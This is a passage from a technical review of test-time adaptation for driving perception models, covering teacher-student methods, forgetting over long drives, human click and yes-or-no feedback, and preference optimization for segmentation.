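*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, from which many current methods descend. CoTTA keeps two copies of the model. The teacher makes predictions for several altered versions of a frame and averages them into a pseudo-label, which the student then learns to reproduce. Afterwards the teacher's weights θ_T move slightly towards the student's weights θ_S:

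θ_T ← (1 − a)·θ_T + a·θ_S

Because a is small, one bad frame hardly affects the teacher. CoTTA also resets a small random share of the weights to their original values as it adapts, to limit forgetting. *FogTTA* (2026) applies a teacher and student to camera detection in fog. The car uses the teacher's detections, and the updates don't slow them down.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from one version of the frame to the next. If the teacher classifies the pedestrian as a signpost in every version, the student learns that error.

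### Why detection is harder than classification

Unlike a classifier, which always produces an answer usable as a pseudo-label, a detector produces nothing for an object it misses, and the student then learns that this part of the image is background. The YOLO11m detector that Mahin and colleagues tested at night found 36% of pedestrians, and 74% of its pedestrian boxes were right, so for every 100 pedestrians its pseudo-labels would contain 36 correct boxes and 13 false ones, and would mark 64 pedestrians as background. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) point out in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that adapting a detector's later stages can't recover an object for which it never proposed a candidate box.

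Entropy minimization can also suppress objects detected with low confidence. Many detectors give each candidate a separate score for whether it is a cyclist. If fog has lowered a cyclist's score to 0.3, entropy minimization pushes it further towards zero, and one gradient step of size 1 takes it to 0.26. *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera, where entropy minimization raised scores that were already high and barely helped the low ones.

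Entropy also says nothing about where a box is, so a detector can become more certain of a cyclist it has placed 2 m too far away. Hu and colleagues tried minimizing the detector's uncertainty about depth as well. Their detectors estimate depth in several ways and combine the estimates z_i, giving more weight to those with a low stated uncertainty σ_i:

z = (Σ z_i/σ_i) / (Σ 1/σ_i)

Three estimates of 20, 21 and 26 m with equal uncertainties combine to give 22.3 m. During adaptation, the uncertainty of one estimate fell much faster than that of the others, although the detector had measured nothing new. If σ for the 26 m estimate drops to a tenth of its original value, the result becomes 25.1 m, and the other two estimates have little effect.

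*Robust Test Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, 2023) also notes that driving data arrives as a sequence of similar frames, whereas most earlier methods assume independently drawn ones. If every pair of n frames has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent frames. For 16 consecutive frames with a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1 independent frames. If a bus fills the view in all 16, normalizing with the new values will correct for the bus as if it were a change in the weather.

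### Results in driving

*KROMA* (Tian, Nayan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test in real bad weather, using a detector that takes camera, lidar and radar input. The researchers trained it on one combination of weather, road type and lighting in K-Radar, then adapted it to nine others. In preliminary experiments, they found that updates without labels could make the detector worse, though they give no figures. They therefore supplied the true 3D boxes to their own method and to all seven methods they compared it with. Their results indicate what run-time adaptation can do when someone labels every training frame, which no driver could do.

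*FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) adapts a lidar detector without labels. It splits the shape of the points in each predicted box into coarse and fine components, much as sound can be split into low and high frequencies. One copy of the detector receives the components that vary little between scans and produces pseudo-labels. A second copy learns to predict the same boxes when the method randomly strengthens or weakens the unstable components.

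Hu and colleagues replaced plain entropy with a loss that gives more weight to uncertain objects, and required neighbouring points on a surface to face in similar directions. *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes TTA-DAME, an entry in a contest on SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset in which weather and light change continuously. The table shows average precision, which is comparable only within a row.

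| Source | Sensor and shift | Labels while adapting | Before | After | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Camera, lidar and radar; K-Radar, average over all ten conditions | Yes | 37.5 | 61.1 | 2.65 frames per second |
| Li and colleagues | Lidar, cars; nuScenes to KITTI | No | 13.8 | 54.7 | 194 ms per sweep |
| Li and colleagues | Lidar, cars; Waymo to KITTI | No | 26.7 | 67.1 | 194 ms per sweep |
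| Li and colleagues | Lidar, cars; KITTI to severe simulated faults and weather | No | 55.0 | 59.6 | 194 ms per sweep |
| Hu and colleagues | Camera; nuScenes, day to night | No | 7.0 | 15.7 | 32 ms per image, up from 26 |
| Hu and colleagues | Camera; nuScenes, sunny to rainy | No | 8.0 | 12.9 | 32 ms per image, up from 26 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Camera; SHIFT, changing weather and light | No | 47.1 | 49.4 | Not reported |

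The largest gains came from adapting a lidar detector to a dataset it wasn't trained on. A detector trained on KITTI's own labels scores 73.5 on KITTI. Adaptation closed about two-thirds of the gap to that score for the detector trained on nuScenes, and 86% for the one trained on Waymo. Much of the original loss probably came from boxes at the wrong height. Before adaptation, the nuScenes detector scored 13.8 when height counted and 45.5 on the overhead view, which ignores height. A measured sensor correction might also fix a consistent vertical error without changing the weights.

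The gain was much smaller when the sensor and location stayed the same and only the data quality changed. The score rose from 67.7 to 71.3 in severe simulated fog and from 59.3 to 64.9 in snow. Across eight kinds of damage, Tent added an average of 0.3 points and CoTTA added 0.7.

For cameras, simple methods achieved most of the improvement. On severely degraded KITTI images, one of the detectors that Hu and colleagues tested scored 4.5 for cars without adaptation, 19.7 with Tent and 23.0 with their own method. Its cyclist score rose only from 0.8 to 5.1. Adaptation can also slightly lower accuracy when conditions have changed little. With the mildest change in brightness, the same detector's car score fell from 45.3 to 44.4 with Tent and 44.9 with their method. *CD-Buffer* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods perform inconsistently across types and severities of weather.

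Jeon and colleagues' TTA-DAME gained 2.3 points over a baseline of 47.1, but that baseline already included a teacher and student, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of adaptation. Random resets contributed 0.7 points, and the rest came from extra training before deployment, a contrast correction and combining several detectors. The method also sent night frames to a separate detector trained on darkened daytime images, so the adapting model never had to handle the shift from day to night. A classifier chose between the two models with 94.5% accuracy.

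Some methods are too slow to keep up with the sensor. KITTI's lidar completes ten sweeps a second, which leaves 100 ms for each. On a high-end desktop graphics card, Tent took 88 ms per sweep, and Li and colleagues' method took 194 ms. MOS, an earlier method that combines stored checkpoints, took more than three seconds. A car could detect objects in every sweep and adapt on only some of them, but it would then respond more slowly to a change in the weather.

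### Prompts and adapters on a frozen backbone

Freezing the backbone, the large part of the network that extracts features, limits the damage a run-time update can do. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompts that alter the image's pixels from prompts that add extra tokens inside the network. Tokens are lists of numbers that a transformer uses to represent patches of an image. In both cases, training changes only the prompt and sometimes a small output layer. Deleting the prompt restores the original backbone exactly, so engineers can always return to a known version.

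The savings are smaller than the number of trained parameters suggests. To work out how to change a token prompt, the system has to calculate gradients through the whole backbone and keep its intermediate signals in memory, which usually take up most of the space. A cheaper approach runs the model twice, with the prompt θ nudged in opposite directions, and estimates the gradient from the difference:

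∇L ≈ [L(θ + αΔ) − L(θ − αΔ)] / (2α) · Δ

Here Δ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and α is the size of the nudge. The method needs only ordinary passes through the network, but it may need many because each estimate is noisy.

Neither approach supplies the missing label. If L is the entropy of the model's own predictions, tuning a prompt to minimize L can make the model more confident in misclassifying the pedestrian as a signpost, just as tuning γ and β can.

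Tian and colleagues freeze the shared weights and train a separate set of additions for each driving condition. Replacing part of this scheme with conventional adapters lowered the average score by only 1.6 points, so the exact form of the additions seems to matter less than keeping them separate.

### Long drives and returns to clear weather

The experiments above mostly last for one pass through a dataset, but a car may adapt for hours. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can deteriorate over that time. In error accumulation, wrong pseudo-labels change the model, and the changed model produces worse pseudo-labels. In the worked example, the misread pedestrian's probability of being a "signpost" reaches 0.92 after eleven steps, so the wrong label would pass a filter that accepts only predictions above 0.9.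 In forgetting, the model loses abilities that its developers had validated before release.

A model can also collapse and give almost everything the same label. If it is fully confident, its predictions have zero entropy, which is the lowest value Tent's loss can take. *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports what looks like a case of this. Tent raised the model's mIoU from 72.4 to 74.2 on ordinary photographs but cut it from 54.4 to 3.3 on damaged versions of the same photographs. With 20 classes, a model that gives every pixel the same label can't score more than 5.

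*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), however, found no downward drift in accuracy when it ran three methods through 256 batches of small photographs with six kinds of damage, without ever resetting the model. When noisy images came back after 160 batches of other damage, Tent's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 74.4% the first time. But a car recording ten frames a second, in batches of 16, would get through 256 batches in about seven minutes, and its frames would resemble one another far more than a collection of photographs does.

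Results on street scenes have been worse. Maharana and colleagues compare segmentation models trained on clear weather and then run through ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow. Normalization updates and Tent ended up performing worse than the unadapted model, while CoTTA continued to outperform it. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested CoTTA on repeated simulated drives from day to night, and its accuracy declined over time at the default learning rate and every other rate except the lowest. At run time there are no labels for choosing a safe learning rate.

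Adapting to fog can damage a model in ways that appear only when the weather clears. *AcTTA* (2026) attributes this to updates that accumulate with no way to reverse them, so the model fails when conditions move back towards those of its training. In the K-Radar experiment, the original detector was trained on an urban night in normal weather, where it scored 50.3 under the stricter of two box-overlap tests. After Tian and colleagues adapted it to nine other conditions, its score on the original condition fell to between 11 and 34 with six of the seven comparison methods.

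These methods received the correct boxes throughout, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the loss. When Tian and colleagues kept training one detector on each condition in turn, it averaged 34.1 over all ten conditions, compared with 37.5 for the unadapted detector. The result varied widely with the order of the conditions. Accurate human labels would therefore not be enough to prevent forgetting.

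### Resets, stored checkpoints and selective updates

The simplest remedy is to return to the original weights from time to time. This limits the damage but also discards useful changes. After a reset in thick fog, the car has a clear-weather detector until it adapts again. Random resets spread this loss out over time. In TTA-DAME, each weight in the student has a 10% chance of resetting at each update, so only 12% of the weights go 20 updates without a reset. The model is stable largely because the teacher hardly changes. Each update moves the teacher's weights 0.01% of the way towards the student's, so even if the student stayed fixed, the teacher would move less than 10% of the way towards it in 1,000 updates.

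A version of CoTTA that keeps the teacher fixed takes the same approach further. In the simulated drives from day to night, it largely avoided the decline and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

Selective methods try to learn only from frames or predictions that are probably right. *AR TTA A Simple Method for Real World Continual Test Time Adaptation* (Sojka, 2023) describes two of them. EATA uses varied samples with low entropy and discourages changes to important weights, while SAR discards noisy samples but still needs a reset to prevent forgetting. On the damaged photographs where Tent fell to 3.3, SAR scored 47.9, still below the unadapted model's 54.4. The best method in that comparison, which also ties the model to its original state, reached 62.7. Its filter cut the time spent adapting by a quarter and lowered the score by less than one point.

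Other selective methods restrict which changes the model can make. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) confines updates to a small set of directions that matter most. Over ten rounds of small, damaged photographs, the method's error was 14.2%, compared with 16.2 to 20.3% for earlier methods. This result is encouraging, but nobody knows yet whether the improvement would hold for a detector on a long drive.

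Stored checkpoints let a car return to a version of its model that worked in similar conditions. Tian and colleagues ran their detector and the comparison methods through nine conditions three times, again with labels. They measured forgetting as the drop in score between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next.

| Method | Main remedy | Score after first visit | Score after third visit | Forgetting before third visit |
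|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTAOD | Decides when to update | 43.3 | 55.9 | 17.5 |
| MOS | Combines stored checkpoints | 48.0 | 56.3 | 11.4 |
| CodeMerge | Merges stored checkpoints | 47.1 | 54.7 | 10.1 |
| AMROD | Random resets | 37.6 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| BECoTTA | Separate expert modules | 37.8 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| KROMA | One stored state per condition | 51.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

Storing checkpoints didn't prevent forgetting when the method blended them. BECoTTA forgot almost nothing but also learned less. KROMA avoided this trade-off by recognizing each returning condition and loading the matching additions, which later training on other conditions could not have altered. It also keeps a new version only if that version outscores the old one on reserved labelled frames, a check that a car couldn't make without labels.

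The test favoured this design. The classifier that recognizes weather, road type and lighting had trained on 300 labelled frames from the same recordings, and for each condition the detector adapted to the beginning of a drive and was tested on the end of the same drive. A new road might be harder, even in a familiar kind of fog. In one condition, an alleyway by day, KROMA had the lowest score of the eight methods, 22 compared with 37 for MOS.

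Testing is also harder because the adapted model depends on the order in which a car meets different conditions. Across five random orders, the comparison methods' scores for a given condition differed from their own averages by 9.7 points on average, while KROMA's differed by 3.0. Nine conditions can occur in 362,880 orders, so a manufacturer that lets cars adapt freely can test only a tiny fraction of the models its customers might end up with.

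## Corrections and yes-or-no answers from people at run time

A person who sees a cyclist in the fog can tell the car where the cyclist is, which is information that its unlabelled frames don't contain. The person can click on an object that the detector missed, answer yes or no to one of its predictions, or name the correct class. Researchers have built run-time methods around each kind of answer, but they have tested them mainly with simulated annotators, which are programs that answer from the true labels. The results show how much prompt, accurate answers would help. Real people are slower and make mistakes, especially in bad visibility.

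### How a click becomes a stored image

*Test-time Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct driving test. Its system adds a trained module to a camera-based 3D detector and keeps all the weights frozen on the road. When a person clicks on a missed cyclist, the system finds a 2D box around the clicked point, cuts that patch out of the image and stores the patch, called a visual prompt, in a buffer.

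In each later frame, a small network condenses the patch into a list of numbers a. The module compares a with the corresponding list b at every position in the new image, using their cosine similarity:

s = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The module uses these values to predict four likely positions, because several objects, such as a row of traffic cones, may resemble one patch. It passes each position and the patch's features to the detector's later layers, which estimate a 3D box. A final filter removes boxes that duplicate existing detections.

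One click can therefore help for as long as the cyclist stays in view, even if the cyclist turns or comes closer. The system deletes a prompt when its matches stay below a confidence threshold. With BEVFormer, a detector that combines several cameras, the buffer held 3.9 prompts on average and never more than 65. About a tenth of an object's prompts stayed in the buffer after the object left the scene, and 17% of those produced a false box.

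Engineers have to train the extra module before deployment. It adds 12 million parameters to MonoDETR, a single-camera detector with 68 million, and slows the detector from 11.1 to 9.1 frames per second.

### What simulated clicks improved

Zhang and colleagues simulated the clicks using the nuScenes dataset. Every five labelled frames (2.5 seconds), a program added a prompt for each true object that had no detection within 2 m. They also removed the class names, so the boxes mark objects without distinguishing a cyclist from a traffic cone. The table shows mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

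| Test | Detector | Without clicks | With clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuScenes data | MonoDETR | 42.6 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary nuScenes data | BEVFormer | 41.1 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary nuScenes data | StreamPETR | 45.0 | 51.6 |
| Rain and night, both absent from training | MonoDETR | 25.2 | 29.0 |
| Objects beyond 30 m, 80% of their training labels removed | MonoDETR | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Trucks and buses, all their training labels removed | MonoDETR | 0.0 | 7.2 |
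| Waymo data, images unchanged | MonoDETR | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Waymo data, images rescaled to the familiar focal length | MonoDETR | 30.8 | 34.1 |

The clicks reduced missed objects without adding many false alarms. At a realistic confidence threshold, BEVFormer's misses fell from 2.9 to 2.1 per frame, and its false alarms stayed at 1.2. The system can't remove false boxes, so clicking doesn't help when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

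More frequent clicks would hardly have helped in rain and darkness. The score was 29.0 with clicks every five frames and 29.4 when the program supplied a fresh patch of every object in every frame. Even with the exact 2D box of every object in every frame, it reached only 33.4. Those boxes gave the detector each object's position in the image, so much of the remaining error probably came from estimating distance, which a click on a camera image doesn't provide.

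A click on a lidar point provides distance. *PinPoint3D* (2025) presents a model that outlines objects and their parts from clicks on 3D points. After training only on indoor scenes, the model recovered most parts of cars in street scans with slightly more than two clicks per part. The paper shows this result in selected examples and gives no scores for them, and the clicks refined the outlines within a single scan.

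In the Waymo test, clicks barely helped until the researchers rescaled the images. Rescaling raised the score by 30 points, and clicks then added another 3.3. As with a turned sensor, one correction to the input replaced separate corrections for each object.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the simulated person with a 2D detector, creating a prompt wherever its boxes disagreed with the 3D ones. BEVFormer gained at most 1.3 points this way, compared with 9.1 from simulated clicks. The 2D detector may miss many of the same objects as the 3D detector, and it also makes its own mistakes.

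### Training on the clicks instead

A system could also use each click to change the model's weights. *DC-TTA* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object from clicks. After a new click, the model draws a new outline, and a training step moves its previous outline towards the new one. Clicks on different parts of an object can pull the weights in conflicting directions, so DC-TTA trains a separate copy of the model for each group of related clicks and then merges the copies.

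Updating a model from people's corrections during use can save them effort. *BrainIAC* (2026) reports that updating a model that outlines lesions in brain scans cut the average number of corrections from 10.35 to 6.78 on a set of brain-injury scans. The share of scans that reached the target accuracy within 15 clicks rose from 39.9% to 69.8%. A user of such a tool sees the outline after every click and can keep correcting it, whereas a harmful update in a moving car could affect thousands of frames before anyone noticed.

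Clicks on a camera image are also poor training labels for a 3D detector. Zhang and colleagues collected simulated 2D corrections and later fine-tuned the MV2D detector on them. With corrections from every frame, its score rose from 42.6 to 43.4. With corrections from every sixth frame, it fell to 39.9, whereas the version with stored prompts and frozen weights scored 49.6.

### Learning from yes and no

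*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) describes BiTTA, a method that updates an image classifier using yes-or-no answers. It uses answers about three images in each batch of 64.

To choose the three images, BiTTA runs each image through the network four times, each time with a random selection of internal signals switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and averages the class probabilities. It then looks up the average probability of the class that the complete network predicted. A low value means the prediction is uncertain, so BiTTA selects the three images with the lowest values for feedback.

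A yes gives a reward R of +1 and a no gives −1. BiTTA changes the weights in the direction that increases the expected reward J, which it estimates with a policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here x is the image, y is the predicted class, and π(y|x) is the average probability of that class over the four runs. A yes raises this probability and a no lowers it. BiTTA also keeps up to 64 recent correct predictions and 64 incorrect ones, and trains on them again with each new batch.

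A yes gives as much information as a full label, but a no gives much less. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a pedestrian the probabilities in the "Before" column and predicts "signpost". The other columns show the result of one training step of size 1, applied directly to the scores used to compute the probabilities.

| Class | Before | After "no" to signpost | After the full label "pedestrian" |
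|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Tree | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Seven other classes together | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

After the "no", the classifier predicts "tree", which it had ranked second and which received most of the probability taken from "signpost". It may need another "no" before "pedestrian" comes first. The full label almost triples the probability of "pedestrian" in one step.

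The information in a yes-or-no answer also depends on how often the model's predictions are right. If half are right, an answer carries one bit. If only one in ten is right, most answers are no and the average falls to 0.47 bits, while a full label can carry up to 3.3 bits. Yes-or-no feedback is therefore least informative under severe shifts, when feedback is most needed.

BiTTA compensates by also training on the other 61 images. Without asking anyone, it gives each of these images a reward of +1 if the averaged prediction agrees with the complete network's prediction, and 0 if they disagree.

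This self-training produces most of the improvement. On CIFAR10-C, a set of small, artificially damaged photographs in ten classes, the unadapted classifier was right 57.2% of the time. Self-training alone raised this to 82.6%, and adding three answers per batch raised it to 87.2%. The answers can't replace self-training, because on their own they gave only 58.9%, less than the 78.4% from recomputing the normalization values.

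Lee and colleagues report that BiTTA beat earlier methods given the same number of yes-or-no answers by an average of 13.3 percentage points. That average seems to include methods that failed badly, such as EATA, which scored 2.2% on the 100-class version of CIFAR10-C. BiTTA beat the best competing method, DeYO, by only 2.8 points on CIFAR10-C, 1.2 on the 100-class version and 0.2 on a set with 200 classes. It beat the best of eight earlier methods by 11.2 points when a classifier trained on photographs had to recognize paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn.

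When images of the same class arrived together, BiTTA still scored 86.9%, while recomputing the normalization values alone gave 26.6%. This is encouraging for driving, where consecutive frames resemble one another. However, all these tests involved image classification with simulated answers, and none involved detecting objects that a model may miss.

### Buying a few full labels

In active test-time adaptation, a person names the correct class of a few selected images. The model trains on these labels and usually on its own confident predictions for other images. Methods differ in which images they select for labeling.

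The image chosen for a person to label is usually the one with the highest entropy. Wang and Ding (2025) argue in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that such images are often too hard to learn from in a single training step. Their method, EATTA, adds a little random noise to each image's internal features and measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes. It selects the image with the largest change for labelling, which they take to lie near the border between the old and new conditions. Since one surprising label can outweigh all the unlabelled images, EATTA also balances the size of the training signals from labelled and unlabelled images.

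*CPATTA* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible labels instead of one. The basic version calculates 1 − p for each labelled image from the old conditions, where p is the model's predicted probability for the correct class, and finds a threshold τ that, say, 80% of these values fall below. For a new image, the set includes every label whose probability p satisfies 1 − p ≤ τ. If τ is 0.7 and the labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the set includes the first two. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty.

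The set contains the correct label about 80% of the time, but only if the new images resemble the old ones. CPATTA therefore keeps adjusting the sets during use, based on how often they contain the model's prediction. It sends the images with the least certain predictions to a person for labeling, and sends more when it detects a new kind of image.

*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) also controls when to request a label. It counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches, because a label should then reinforce an adaptation that is already working. It picks the image in that batch whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. A car using this rule might request few labels as it enters dense fog and predictions become uncertain, while CPATTA would request more.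 No driving study has compared the two methods.

The table shows accuracy in percent. PACS is the set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and ImageNet-C contains damaged photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Test | Human input | Unadapted | Adapted without people | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiTTA | CIFAR10-C | 3 yes-or-no answers per 64 images | 57.2 | 81.7 (SoTTA) | 87.2 |
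| BiTTA | PACS | 3 yes-or-no answers per 64 images | 43.4 | 64.0 (EATA) | 75.6 |
| CPATTA | PACS | Up to 300 labels in total | – | – | 75.3 |
| EATTA | ImageNet-C | 1 label per batch | 18.0 | 43.1 (ETA) | 46.2 |
| WISE-ATTA | ImageNet-C | 1 label per 64 images | 18.0 | 43.1 (ETA) | 46.7 |
| WISE-ATTA | ImageNet-C | 1 label per 128 images | 18.0 | 43.1 (ETA) | 45.8 |

On ImageNet-C, human feedback improved on an automatic method by only about three points. Extra labels brought diminishing returns. In another test by Huzaifa and colleagues, one label for every five batches cut the error on sketches from 66.8% to 59.1%. On artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, labelling three batches in five worked almost as well as labelling all of them.

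Choosing images cleverly seems to matter less than how a model learns from their labels. When Shi and colleagues replaced CPATTA's selection with random choice, accuracy on PACS fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, still slightly above the 67.9% they measured for EATTA. Many questions were also unnecessary, because on PACS the model had already predicted the right class for about a third of the images CPATTA sent to people and almost half of those EATTA sent.

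BiTTA and CPATTA reached similar accuracy on PACS with the same type of network, although other details differed. BiTTA used at most about 470 yes-or-no answers. Whether these take less time than 300 labels depends on how quickly people can give each kind of feedback.

### How fast people answer

Lee and colleagues cite timings from a 2010 experiment by Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos. People took 11.7 seconds on average to choose one of 50 classes for an image and were wrong 12.7% of the time. They took 1.6 seconds to say whether two images showed the same class and were wrong 0.8% of the time. At these speeds, 470 yes-or-no answers take about 13 minutes and 300 labels almost an hour. PACS has only seven classes, so choosing one would take less time than choosing among 50. The experiment also used still images and a 2010 interface, and judging a faint box in moving traffic is a different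 task.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 24 m in 1.6 seconds and 176 m in 11.7 seconds. The operator needs more time to receive the image and notice the question. The car would reach a barely moving cyclist 60 m ahead in four seconds. A driver who notices that the car has not detected the cyclist should brake, and clicking first would delay that. Run-time feedback works better for objects that stay in view for a while and conditions that last many minutes.

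Stored patches tolerate some delay because they can match an object seen from many angles. But when Zhang and colleagues dropped every other frame to simulate faster traffic, BEVFormer's gain fell from 9.1 points to 5.7.

The evidence on late labels conflicts. Lee and colleagues found that BiTTA lost little accuracy when answers arrived several batches late, but Huzaifa and colleagues report that active methods degrade sharply. BiTTA may cope better because it trains repeatedly on stored answers and relies heavily on self-training. The two groups also used different datasets.

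### How many cars one person could serve

Suppose a car uses one camera at ten frames per second, so a batch of 64 frames lasts 6.4 seconds, and each question concerns one object. At the 2010 speeds, BiTTA's three answers per batch take 4.8 seconds, so one person working without a break could serve 1.3 cars. One full label per batch takes 11.7 seconds, so each car would need almost two people. With one label every five batches, a person could serve 2.7 cars, and a fleet of 4,000 cars would need almost 1,500 people on duty.

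These estimates assume that the software chooses what to ask. A person who clicks on missed objects must also search for them. Even with simulated clicks, BEVFormer missed two objects per frame, so the person would have to search six camera views every 2.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that frequent human feedback may be difficult even in cars that let the driver look away for part of the trip. They suggest tracking the driver's eyes instead of asking for clicks, but a driver also looks at many things that the car has already detected.

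### Confident mistakes and poor visibility

Asking people only about uncertain predictions saves time but misses confident errors. *iSAGE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling aerial images with clicks, points out that an automatic selector can't distinguish a confident error from a confident correct prediction. A person can, but only by looking at predictions the selector wouldn't have chosen. A selector based on confidence would also probably not have flagged the pedestrians that detectors missed in Mahin and colleagues' night-time tests.

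BiTTA can reinforce confident errors. If 50 of the 61 unqueried predictions in a batch pass the agreement test and 90% of those are right, BiTTA gives five wrong predictions a reward of +1, which is more than the three human answers in the batch.

Operators could reserve some questions for randomly chosen frames. If the model is wrong in 2% of its confident frames, checking 150 confident frames at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Random checks would reveal that a problem exists, but would rarely catch a particular missed pedestrian in time.

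People may also be unable to tell what the right answer is. A remote operator usually sees the same camera image that the detector receives, often with less detail because of video compression. If fog or glare hides a pedestrian in that image, an operator who can answer only yes or no has to guess.

The simulated annotators don't have this problem. On CIFAR10-C, their answers are based on the labels of the original, undamaged photographs. Lee and colleagues flipped some answers to simulate mistakes, and BiTTA remained more accurate than an earlier active method. But real errors would not be random. People would probably make most of them on the dark or foggy images that are also hard for the model, and BiTTA requests feedback specifically on images with uncertain predictions.

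A larger AI model could answer faster than a person, but it may have trouble with the same images. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to label images for the earlier active method, it was wrong 40% of the time, and the method's accuracy fell substantially. GPT-4o is from 2024, and current models would probably do better, although they can't recover missing detail either.

### Review after the drive and shared corrections

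Reviewing recordings after the drive removes the time pressure and makes distant pedestrians easier to identify. A pedestrian too faint to recognize at 80 m may be obvious at 20 m, four seconds later at 15 m/s. The reviewer can identify the pedestrian in the later frame and follow them back to the earlier one. The reviewer can also add the distance from the lidar data, and a second person can check doubtful cases. If a pedestrian left no visible trace in the earlier frame, the reviewer should note that, because training on that label would teach the detector to report pedestrians without visible evidence.

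Reviewing a mistake later doesn't help the car that made it, and the rest of the fleet isn't corrected until a new release. Editing stored examples could shorten that delay. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a detector that compares new images with a memory of normal ones. Quality engineers, who already review the detector's errors, can correct particular mistakes by editing the memory, without retraining the network.

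Visual prompts could work similarly across a fleet. Zhang and colleagues filled a buffer with internet pictures of 12 cars and six buses, then left it unchanged during the test drives, with no clicks. The detector had trained with only a fifth of the usual vehicle labels. Its score rose from 3.2 to 20.9 for cars and from 0.4 to 17.4 for buses. When the buffer contained only black saloon cars, the car score was 13.8, so a shared collection needs varied examples.

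If a few reviewers assembled such a collection from one morning's fog, thousands of cars could use it, with very little human work per car. The cars would need similar cameras or rescaled images, as the Waymo test showed. A bad example would also reach every car. Adding pictures of a dog and a kangaroo to the buffer didn't change the car score, but Zhang and colleagues report no test with misleading pictures of vehicles or pedestrians. Engineers could replay recorded drives with the new collection before releasing it. If it caused false detections, they could restore the detector's previous behaviour by deleting the faulty pictures, because the detector's weights never changed.

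## Tuning perception models on human preferences

A reviewer who checks recordings after a drive could also compare two versions of the model's output for the same frame and pick the better one. This takes far less work than drawing a mask around every object. The usual way to train on such choices is direct preference optimization (DPO), which was developed for language models, where people choose between two answers to the same question. DPO has to be adapted for perception models because they normally produce only one output per image and don't assign a probability to that output as a whole. Researchers have found several ways to do this for segmentation, mostly on medical images, but there is little evidence from driving.

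### The DPO loss

A language model gives every possible answer y to a question x a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's words. DPO trains one copy of the model and keeps another frozen as a reference. It defines the reward of an answer as the amount by which training has raised the answer's log probability:

r(y) = ln [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_θ is the copy in training and π_ref is the reference. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

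L = −ln σ(β[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the new rewards in it. At the start the two copies are identical, so both rewards and the margin between them are 0, and with β = 1 the loss is 0.693. If the margin grows to 1, the loss falls to 0.313. That happens, for example, when the preferred answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

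The loss depends only on the margin, which is also about 1 if the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and that of the rejected one falls from 0.30 to 0.083. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. This may be one reason for a problem that Nam, Jang and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, which is that DPO alone often makes the training of segmentation models unstable.

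### From answers to masks and boxes

A language model samples its words at random, so it can answer the same question in two ways, but a segmentation model usually gives the same mask every time. Changing the threshold is one way to get several masks. If the model gives a pixel a 0.3 probability of belonging to a tumour, the mask includes that pixel at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this method with the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to produce four candidates per image.

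Nam and colleagues object that thresholds produce too little variety, since each mask is a larger or smaller version of the next. They switch off random parts of the network instead, as BiTTA does to measure uncertainty. *SARFA* (2026) relies on SAM, which can output several masks for one object.

To replace the probability of an answer, Nam and colleagues treat each pixel as a separate yes-or-no prediction:

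ln π(mask) = average over all pixels of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

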